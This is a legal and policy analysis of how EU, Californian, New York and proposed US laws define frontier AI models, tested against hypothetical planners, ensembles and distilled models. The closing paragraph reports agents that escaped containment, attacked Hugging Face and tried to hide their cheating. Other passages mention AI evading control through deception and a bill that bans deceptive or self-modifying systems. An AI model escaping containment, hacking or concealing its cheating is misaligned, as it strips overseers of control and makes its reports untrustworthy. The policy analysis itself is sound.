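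If the company merges the specialists into one network, the Commission counts the compute behind all the weights it combined. The total is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. California's statute has no rule on merging, but a single network that took this much computation to produce fits its definition fairly well. The company could avoid both results by keeping the specialists in separate files.

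The definitions produce this difference because they apply to a *model*, not to the *system* that customers use. The conditions on generality have a similar effect. Suppose each specialist were trained only on material from its own field, but with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would put it over both compute thresholds. California might not count any of them as a foundation model, because their data and purpose would be narrow. Europe would not count them as general-purpose models if each could do only a few kinds of task. This would be true even though the company had combined them into a general product. The compute-only formula would cover every specialist.

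How serious the gap is depends on what the ensemble can do that its members cannot. If the virology specialist can guide a novice through making a weapon, that model is just as dangerous without the router, and a lower compute threshold would cover it. The ensemble adds danger when a harmful project needs several skills, such as a cyberattack in which one specialist finds a flaw, another writes the code and a third deceives the staff. Such projects require the specialists to cooperate over many steps, which is the kind of work small models have done worst at.

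### Distilled models in New York and Europe

The company could also make its specialists by distilling a much larger model. New York's first text counted some distilled models as frontier models, but according to the law firm A&O Shearman, the law applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model under that text but had no duties.

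The clause would probably have missed the 50 specialists too, because it covered a distilled model only if that model's computing cost more than $5 million. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a lawyer's note written while California's SB 1047 was pending, cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million to $10 million. At that price, each specialist costs between $2.8 million and $4 million. All 50 cost at least $140 million, but the clause did not add up the costs of separate models.

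Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendment removed the clause along with the dollar thresholds. The law therefore mainly lost coverage of expensive small models from companies that had already spent heavily on large ones. Those companies still have duties for their large models, but a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

The EU also leaves the parent's training out of the distilled model's total. But the European Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A small model that a company distils from its own systemic-risk model might therefore count as a later stage of the parent and inherit its status. This argument is weaker if the small model had its own large pre-training run, and it does not apply if an outside firm does the distilling.

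Harned points out that a company could train a large parent model but sell only the distilled model in Europe. The Commission could respond by testing the distilled model and designating it if its capabilities matched those of the leading models. New York's amended law doesn't give officials that power.

### Adding up the compute

The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the total compute of all the models in a product. This would cover the 50 specialist models whether or not the company merged them.

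A definition that added up the training compute of every model in a system would also cover many ordinary products. An app that turns a spoken request into a birthday card might use a transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a language model trained with 9 × 10^25 and an image generator trained with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.11 × 10^26, so the app would pass California's threshold even though none of its models does. The app's maker trained none of these models, and combining them has not made any of them better at designing a weapon.

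The maker may not know the total either, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Sakana AI would have this problem with Fugu, which draws on a changing pool of other companies' models. Sakana AI also lets customers exclude particular models from the standard version, so the same product could be over the threshold for one customer and under it for another.

A simple sum also overcounts compute when the models share a base model. Suppose the company had trained one base model with 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP and made each of the 50 specialists by adding 10^23. Each specialist's total would still be 4 × 10^24, and the sum would still be 2 × 10^26. But that sum counts the base model 50 times, and the company would have performed only 8.9 × 10^24 operations. A workable rule would have to count shared training once. The Commission's approach already suggests this, since it would treat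 specialists that one provider develops from a single pre-training run as the same model.

Even a correct total of training compute would be a poor measure of an ensemble's ability. The total rises with every model added, even if that model adds nothing to the ensemble's ability. Li and colleagues found that adding models brought diminishing returns, and that a small, well-chosen group could have more potential than a larger random one. The total can also be low for a capable ensemble. The six models in MAESTRO have about 42 billion parameters combined. If each had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, as one small model in the Commission's annex was, their training would have taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a tenth of California's.

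A narrower rule could add up only the models that one company trained and designed to work together. The company would know all the figures, and the rule would not cover the birthday-card app. It would cover the 50 specialists, but not Fugu or a patchwork of agents from many firms. The company might also avoid the rule by selling the specialists separately and letting someone else publish the router, which costs very little to build. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still offers a reason to look beyond single models: an assessor who examines one component in isolation can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole.

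### Are the large models behind them already covered?

A defender of the current definitions could argue that capable small models mostly come from large ones, whose developers already have duties. The argument is a good one when a company distils its own frontier model into 50 specialists, because the state already knows who the company is and a large developer must have a safety framework for the original model. Tests of that model would probably reveal many of the dangerous abilities that the specialists could inherit.

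But those duties concern the parent. California does not require a report on what the specialists can do or whether they still refuse harmful requests after their extra training. If an outside firm trains them on the parent's answers, the parent's developer may not know they exist.

The parent may not be a frontier model either. Two of the 20 small models that Li and colleagues tested are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that is not known to have taken 10^26 operations to train. Others are ordinary open models fine-tuned for a particular subject. The ensemble that Zhang and colleagues built sent about 40% of the questions from a medical exam to a model made by a small group of university students.

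## Who decides a doubtful case, and how would they read the words?

A developer's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a law covers a doubtful system. If they conclude that the company's planner or ensemble is not a frontier model, the company publishes nothing, and California doesn't require it to explain why. Before an official can challenge that conclusion, they have to learn that the system exists, disagree with the lawyers, and decide that the case is worth pursuing. In California that official is the attorney general, who can sue, and a state court would decide whether the law covers the system.

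In Europe, the Commission's AI Office decides doubtful cases. It has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and can demand information, test a model, fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover, and have the model withdrawn from the market. But the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A doubtful case could therefore be settled in one of these dialogues, with no published ruling for other companies to consult.

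### Ordinary meaning and purpose

If a case does reach a court, a lot depends on how the judge interprets the statute. A judge who keeps to *ordinary meaning* asks how a competent reader would have understood the words when the legislature passed them, and relies on grammar, dictionaries and the rest of the statute. A judge who reads for *purpose* asks what problem the legislature wanted to solve and prefers the reading that solves it. Most judges do some of both, but they differ over which should prevail when the two conflict.

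In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the ordinary meaning of an old definition and held that newer equipment fell outside it. In 1991 Congress had restricted calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system". The definition covers equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and can also dial those numbers.

Facebook sent automatic texts to warn users when someone tried to log in to their accounts from a new device. Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, received these texts, could not stop them, and sued. Facebook's equipment took numbers from a database rather than generating them. The case depended on whether the law's phrase about number generators applied to "store" as well as "produce". If it applied only to "produce", the law covered any equipment that stored numbers and dialed them automatically, as an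 appeals court had held.

All nine justices sided with Facebook, mainly because a modifier at the end of a series normally applies to the whole series, and the comma before this one supported that reading. They also pointed out that Duguid's reading would cover virtually all modern cell phones. Duguid argued that number generators were going out of use, so a law limited to them would soon be out of date. The Court held that, even if so, it "cannot rewrite the TCPA [the 1991 act] to update it for modern technology".

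Shanor describes the number generator as obsolescent in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. VOA reported that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo said the ruling would let companies subject the public to "a nonstop wave of unwanted calls and texts".

The Court considered the statute's purpose but described it narrowly. Congress had worried that machines dialing at random would reach emergency lines, and that machines dialing in sequence would tie up every line at one business. Duguid relied on a broader purpose, protecting privacy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the opinion, compared his reading to a chainsaw where Congress "meant to use a scalpel", according to Courthouse News. A lawyer who appeals to a statute's purpose therefore also has to convince the judge of how broadly to describe it.

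### What Duguid would mean for California's definition

Like the reference to a number generator, California's phrase "trained on a broad data set" describes a technique, so it may stop fitting as the technique changes. The phrase "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" should last longer because it describes what a model can do.

The Court's rule about modifiers could also affect California's compute total. The list of later work that counts toward that total ends with the words "a preceding foundation model". If those words apply to the whole list, reinforcement learning counts only when it improves an earlier foundation model. The general planner that learned in 5,000 simulators had no earlier model. Its compute still counts if all its practice was the "original training run", which is the natural reading, but its developer could also use the rule to argue that the compute doesn't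 count.

A judge who follows the cell-phone argument in Duguid would probably find it much harder to accept that the definition covers the ensemble than that it covers the planner. If simulated experience can be a data set, the definition covers a few enormous training runs and no everyday products. But treating any group of cooperating models as one model might bring in the birthday-card app, whose three ordinary models together exceed the threshold.

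Duguid doesn't bind a California court interpreting a California statute. California courts also start with the plain meaning, but they turn to purpose and legislative history when the words allow more than one reading, as "data set" and "system" both do. The history would help the state, but a developer could also point out that the legislature wanted to reach a small number of companies and deliberately dropped the models below the compute threshold.

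### How the EU's court reads

The Court of Justice of the European Union considers a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the law it belongs to. The law's versions in the EU's 24 official languages are equally authoritative, so the position of a comma in the English version would rarely settle a case. Recitals help the court interpret an article but cannot override it.

UsedSoft v Oracle (2012) contrasts with Duguid. EU law lets the buyer of a copy of a program resell it. Oracle's customers downloaded its software under permanent licences, and Oracle argued that it had licensed the copies, not sold them. The court read "sale" broadly enough to include these licences. Otherwise, it reasoned, a supplier could avoid the rule by calling the contract a licence. The same reasoning would count against a company that kept its 50 specialist models in separate files to stay below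 a threshold.

The court has also looked at a product as a whole. In 2017 it held that Uber provided a transport service, although Uber had described itself as an electronic intermediary between drivers and passengers. The Commission could use that ruling to argue that an ensemble is one model. The argument would be weak, because the AI Act distinguishes models from systems, and a court that interprets a law by its purpose must still respect the legislature's distinctions.

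The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the court is free to disagree with them. This helps anyone arguing for coverage of a planner or a robot policy that produces no language, because the list of outputs is in the guidelines and not in Article 3. The court would first ask whether the model has "significant generality".

The table compares the two ways of reading in cases where the definitions give no clear answer.

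| System | Disputed words | Ordinary meaning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General planner | "data set" (California) | Arguable either way | Covered, if its skills work outside the simulators |
| Guide network with library | "trained" (California) | Probably not covered | Covered, if the product can cause a catastrophe |
| 50 specialists and a router | "model" (California) | Probably not covered | Covered, if they can do together what none can do alone |
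| Office agent with separate copies | "cumulative" (EU systemic-risk test) | Arguable either way | Not covered, since no copy gains from another's training |
| Frontier-scale language model trained on analog chips | Operations as a unit (both) | Arguable either way | Covered |

Reading for purpose usually extends the law to dangerous systems, but it excludes the office agent. It also makes planning harder, because several of the answers in the last column depend on what the system can do, which a developer may not know until training is over. Reading the words by their ordinary meaning lets a company plan, but it also lets the company design a system to fall outside the definition.

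### What the Commission can change

The Commission can most easily change its own guidelines, which it has promised to review as technology and markets develop. It could add motor commands to the list of outputs in the criterion for general-purpose models. This would change what the AI Office enforces without changing the meaning of the Act.

The European Commission changes the systemic-risk threshold by delegated act. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, it "shall adopt" such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but it has no deadline, and the Commission first judges whether a change is necessary. Recital 111 describes the threshold as "initial" and provides for it to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

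The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Either body can block the act within three months, or extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

Article 97 lists every provision that gives the Commission this kind of power, and Article 3 is not among them. So the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, add benchmarks, and rewrite the criteria for designating models, but only the EU's legislature can amend the definition of a general-purpose model.

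The same limit applies to designation, which is the Commission's best tool for an unusual model. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. As listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the number of parameters, the data, the kinds of input and output, and the compute. For compute, the annex accepts estimates of a training run's cost, duration or energy use in place of a count of floating-point operations. A model trained in integers or on analog chips could therefore have an official total of zero floating-point operations and still appear large by these estimates.

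In its advice on AI agents, the European Commission also says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". This supports designating an agent that has become dangerous by writing itself better notes, even though its parameters haven't changed.

But the Commission can designate only a *general-purpose* model. Suppose a company trains a model that only designs viruses, and does it better than any language model. The Commission cannot designate that model, however dangerous it is, because it is too narrow. The Commission also could not designate a library of attack programs sold without a guide network, unless it could show that the library was a model.

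### Who has to prove what

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider contesting the presumption of systemic risk to give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception, so the provider must produce the evidence.

According to the guidelines, the provider can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced models. It can also argue that the model presents no systemic risk despite matching them, but not because safeguards make it safe. The European Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a risk, which implies that the risk exists.

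Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. Contesting the presumption doesn't suspend any duties. If the provider wins, the extra duties end when the Commission informs it of the decision, but the Commission can still designate the model later.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. No standard test compares a model that plans power grids with a chatbot, so if the planner is above the threshold, its provider would struggle to show that it lags behind. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case, so the lack of tests helps the provider. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new reasons.

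### The 2026 threshold review

The Commission has been considering a change to the 10^25 threshold since at least mid-2025. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In October the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports on general-purpose models, including work on compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and how to account for a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

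In February 2026 the threshold review was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year. Citing an internal note seen by MLex, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists the criteria for systemic risk among the "de-prioritised" items. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by 9 April the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold, although experts and governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the existing threshold in the following months.

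The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. If the Commission adopted a delegated act in December 2026, the act would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, unless Parliament and the Council both said before then that they would not object.

A higher compute threshold would remove some ordinary language models from the category, but it would not capture models that become highly capable with little compute. Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that many models are probably above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute. For unusual architectures, the criteria matter more than the threshold, and the Commission moved those criteria down its list.

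### What the states can change

California gave its officials less power than the Commission has. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation. The legislature replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check this. Compute meets both criteria well, so the department has reason to keep it as a measure.

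The department's task covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the separate definition of a foundation model, which contains the three conditions about data, design and adaptability. The department could recommend a new compute threshold every year without considering whether a planner's experience is a data set. The legislature can still change those conditions itself.

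New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that an American agency's rule can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. On that principle, New York might resolve the planner's case with a rule that "data set" includes simulated experience. A rule that deleted the data-set condition, or replaced 10^26 with another figure, would need clear permission from the legislature. The same is true in Illinois, where the conditions and the threshold are also in the statute.

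### Small electric motors

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, a federal agency will probably write the detailed definition. Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts used to have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court now accepts an agency's reading only if it finds that reading persuasive.

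*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. An energy-saving law requires the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of the term doesn't settle every case. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower wasn't small. In 2011 a court upheld the department's definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the definition reasonable.

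Today the court would compare the two definitions and choose the better one. The department could still argue that Congress implicitly let it define the term by telling it to set standards, but that argument is weaker than it was. An agency that tried to define "broad data set" or "model" without express permission would be in the same position.

Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in Loper Bright, warned that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding what rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that this is somewhat overstated, because Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, give an example from pesticide law, where a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the responsible agency declares to be one.

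Even with permission, an agency acts slowly. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates of six months to more than four years for a federal rule, averaging 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 at the Food and Drug Administration. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow about elevenfold in 1.5 years. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced chips to China. Congress can also set a faster procedure in the statute.

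### Changing the number or changing the measure

Letting an agency update a threshold may not be enough if the threshold measures the wrong thing. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, but the rest of the definition was fixed. If developers had learned to build dangerous models with very little compute, the agency could have lowered the threshold, which would also have covered many harmless models, but it could not have switched to testing what models can do.

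A broader permission raises a problem under the *major questions doctrine*, which requires an agency to have "clear congressional authorization" to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used that name in 2022 in West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency, when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical law that requires licences for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department set and update the "technical conditions" that define them. For ten years the department uses a compute threshold. Then a new kind of AI reaches the frontier with little compute, so the department adds a capabilities test. A developer could argue that Congress never clearly authorised a new and larger licensing scheme based on less objective criteria, and a court inclined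 against regulation might agree. The department's best answer would be that Congress wrote "technical conditions" rather than "compute threshold" because it expected the measure to change.

The EU's wording is safer on this point because Article 51 lets the Commission supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks and indicators without new legislation. It is less clear whether the Commission could drop floating-point operations altogether, since the article lets it amend the thresholds but has no provision for replacing the unit they are measured in.

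### The supercomputer rule

The United States has already had this problem with supercomputers. In the 1990s and early 2000s, its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS). Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers.

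Eventually the measure itself stopped working, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls over the next several years as "ineffective at best". One cause was clustering. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out that the controls applied to each computer separately, while buyers could link many weaker machines into a powerful one. No single limit could fix this, because a limit low enough to prevent it would also have restricted ordinary office computers.

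An ensemble of small models creates nearly the same problem for a threshold that applies to one model at a time. The comparison is imperfect. Linking computers reliably adds up their speed, but linking small models has so far added much less ability than their total compute would suggest. The export controls also had to deal with a product that millions of people bought, whereas few companies train models with anywhere near 10^26 operations.

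Legislators still have reasons to hand an agency only the number. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, identify three worries: that sudden changes will disrupt companies' plans, that an agency will extend the law far beyond what the legislature intended, and that it will lack the expertise to write good definitions. They recommend regularly scheduled reviews, a competent agency with enough staff, and a *purpose clause* that limits what an update can do. One of their examples would confine updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. With a clause like that, a judge deciding a case about a planner or an ensemble would also no longer have to guess how broadly to describe the law's purpose.

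## Would a differently built definition do better?

The definitions now in force are mostly based on what went into a model. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major frontier AI rule relies on the assumption that developers get more capable models by scaling up pretraining. If progress starts to come from other sources, those rules will fit badly just as new risks appear. A legislature could instead define frontier AI by what a system can do, how dangerous or unfamiliar it is, how close it comes to the leading systems, or who built it.

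Five hypothetical systems gave the present definitions the most trouble:

- the general planner, which learned in 5,000 simulators with 2 × 10^26 operations and has no language
- the general robot policy, which used as much compute and outputs only motor commands
- the guide network with its library of programs, which took 10^23 operations of training and 10^26 of search
- the office agent that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train and now learns only by writing notes
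- the 50 specialists and a router, at 4 × 10^24 operations per specialist

This comparison assumes that each of them can cause one of the catastrophes on California's list, such as a billion-dollar cyberattack without human oversight. The chess-only planner, which took 2 × 10^26 operations and is harmless, tests whether a definition covers too much.

### Performance equal to a 2024 model

SB 1047, as the California Senate passed it in May 2024, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Performance was to be judged on benchmarks commonly used for leading foundation models. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this clause was meant to keep the bill from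 going out of date as developers learned to do more with less compute.

For language models, the clause would have worked roughly as planned. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a model trained at the end of 2026 needs only about 10^25 operations to match one trained with 10^26 in mid-2024. The clause would therefore cover the 4 × 10^25 language model that California's present law leaves out, and it would extend to smaller training runs each year without a new vote.

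The 2024 model needed for comparison may never have existed, since no model is known to have passed 10^26 operations before 2025. A developer would have to estimate how a 2024 model of that size would have scored, and two honest developers could easily disagree.

The clause does little for the five hard cases. SB 1047's first criterion has no conditions about data or generality, so it already covers the general planner and the robot policy, but it also covers the chess-only planner. The general planner would score nothing on benchmarks written in words. The library and the notes don't count, since the clause still depends on the compute that *trained* the model. Each specialist is too small for now, but a new one trained with the same compute around the end of 2027 would probably be covered.

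A definition could drop compute and rely only on tests of what the system can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions with several layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Testing capability directly removes one layer, but it comes too late for any duty meant to apply during training.

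The EU's general-purpose AI category already includes a capability test, but it has no scale for measuring capability. Caputo asked in early 2025 whether the category covered GPT-3 or even GPT-2, two of OpenAI's early language models. The Commission's guidelines later went back to compute and language, which made GPT-3 fairly easy to classify because it writes text and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Those criteria don't help classify a planner that has no language. A fair test of such a planner's generality would need a set of control and planning tasks that regulators could also give to a chatbot.

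### Ability to do serious harm

Executive Order 14110's longer definition, which the interim compute rule stood in for, came closest to defining models by risk. It covered an AI model that met all of these conditions:

- it learned from broad data
- it "generally uses self-supervision"
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts
- it performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so

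The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a developer could not avoid the definition by training its model to refuse such tasks.

This definition correctly leaves out the chess-only planner and the driving-only model. It also handles the office agent better than the other definitions do, because giving an agent a folder of notes is a very easy modification. If the notes let the agent break into hundreds of networks, the definition covers its model, even though the model's parameters never changed.

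The definition probably would not cover the general planner, however, because it learned by trial and error instead of self-supervision. That result is perverse, since the planner meets the risk condition in full. The guide network may be too small. Training a network with 10 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, and 10 billion is at the very bottom of "tens of billions". The specialists are big enough, at 45 billion parameters each, so the definition would cover a virology specialist that could guide a novice through making a weapon. It would not cover three specialists that are dangerous only when they work together, because the order treated a model as a component. The robot policy learned from text and pictures first and probably has enough parameters at that scale, so the definition would cover it.

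Most of these failures come from the technical conditions, which a legislature could delete. A definition that covered any AI system able to do one of the listed things would include all five systems and exclude the chess program. But it would be hard to determine which systems met that definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes risk as even harder to measure than capability. Also, the only way for a company to learn whether it was covered would be to run the dangerous-capability tests that the law is supposed to make covered companies run. A careless company would skip the tests and truthfully say it knew of no danger.

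### Systems that regulators don't know yet

Frontier models are singled out partly because nobody can predict everything they will do. An *epistemic* definition would use that uncertainty directly by covering systems that regulators do not yet understand. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* bases this approach on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which forbids manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States, and any chemical not on the list counts as new.

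An AI version could require a developer to notify a regulator about any system of a kind not yet on a register. This alternative suits unfamiliar architectures best, because the first large planner, robot policy or searched library would be new by any standard, whatever it learned from or outputs. The chess-only planner would also be new, but it would leave the category once the regulator had reviewed it.

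It is hard to decide when two systems are the same. A laboratory can check a chemical's structure, but a regulator has no similar test for whether an updated model is still the one it reviewed. If every change counts as a new system, Cursor's coding model would need about 1,750 entries a year. If small changes don't count, the office agent could stay on the register as a familiar product even after its notes had turned it into something else. The chemicals law's definition of a chemical substance leaves out mixtures, and a router that joins the 50 specialists might likewise not count as new if each specialist were already registered.

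The test also needs a lower limit, since students and hobbyists build new systems every day. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that a legislature would have to choose a proxy for the unknown or let a regulator sort models by a set procedure. A legislature that chose a proxy would most likely return to compute.

### A line that moves with the leaders

A definition can also depend on how far a system is behind the best. Besides the EU's fixed threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers *frontier-connected* thresholds, one of which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The paper's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet that threshold from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator's workload would stay about the same.

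With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the line would be at 5 × 10^25. The general planner and the robot policy are above it, and so is the chess-only planner, because the rule still considers only compute. The other three hard cases are below it. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the line will pass 2 × 10^26 in about ten months, and the law will no longer cover the general planner, even though its abilities won't have changed.

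The rule handles one earlier case well, because an office agent that keeps learning without improving would never cross the threshold. But applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

In their auditing paper, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use performance instead, counting general-purpose AI as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on general benchmarks. Applying that test to finished products solves much of the ensemble problem, because the assessor tests the router and its specialists together. It could do the same for the guide network with its library and the agent with its notes. The planner and the robot policy still could not answer benchmark questions posed in words.

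Whether a relative line makes sense depends on the danger the law addresses. It suits a law meant to give officials early warning of what the newest models can do, but works much less well in a law against biological weapons, since a model that can guide a novice through making one is no safer when ten better models exist.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the largest developers as companies. The rules would cover a company based on something like how much it spends on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank as a whole instead of licensing each loan.

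This definition covers all five hard cases if they come from a developer that spends heavily. Nobody has to decide whether a library is a model or whether experience is a data set. Developers also have less reason to split one model into 50 files, because doing so no longer affects whether they are covered.

A definition based on the company can miss a dangerous system built by a company below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's tier for large developers, for example, has a revenue test as well as a spending test, so a start-up could spend several billion dollars training a planner and stay out of that tier until it had enough revenue. Caputo thinks regulators have implicitly relied on there being only a handful of known companies, and that many more could reach the frontier if pretraining stopped being the main route. Company-based rules also cover everything a large firm builds, including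 its chess programs, unless the law specifies which products matter. A duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would still require a definition of a frontier model.

A similar rule could be based on hardware. Caputo notes that Executive Order 14110 had a second trigger, for data centres able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. If a legislature applied such a rule regardless of what the machines compute, it would cover the library's search if the company ran it in one place. A data centre at the threshold, running at full speed, would finish that search in less than 12 days. The specialists would fall well below the threshold, since 2,300 H100s at half their peak speed can train one of them in 40 days.

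### The superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines several of these methods. It has not become law. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office describes the bill's purpose as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control".

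The central definition has two branches. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, described the first as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By the time the bill was introduced, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that *exceeds* human ability. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that the system must beat people in most domains or tasks. The change matters a great deal if some models already roughly match people at most things.

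The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that the official section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This definition depends only on compute, and its threshold is one-tenth of California's. It covers the general planner and the robot policy, but also the chess-only planner and the driving-only model. Covering a system by mistake has far more serious consequences here than under the state laws. A company that California covers by mistake has to publish some documents, whereas this bill would stop its work, and violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

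A third part bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, any one of which is enough. Developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system would be illegal, even inside a company. The six include:

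- "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to deceive humans
- the ability to modify its own functions

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports the last three.

These traits do better than any enacted definition on the hard cases. They apply to a system, so they cover the specialists as a group, and they don't depend on the training method. A library of attack programs with its guide network has the hacking trait. The office agent has it too, and arguably modifies its own functions whenever it rewrites its notes.

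They also cover many programs that have nothing to do with superintelligence. A poker program deceives humans every time it bluffs. Software that predicts when factory machines will need repair, and keeps adjusting itself to new data, modifies its own functions in the plain sense. A court might exclude such programs if it treated "could lead to" as an extra condition, but not if it decided that having a listed trait is enough.

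Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. It cites the sponsors' own press release, which says that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but, as Reason observes, the bill does not apply "greatly" to "automate".

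Going by the bill's wording, the charge is right about the leading models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that answers a different worry. A stronger defence is that the sponsors want to stop those models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' announcement cited an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by more than a thousand OpenAI agents that had escaped containment and tried to hide their cheating. A ban on such agents would be partly a response to things AI has already done.

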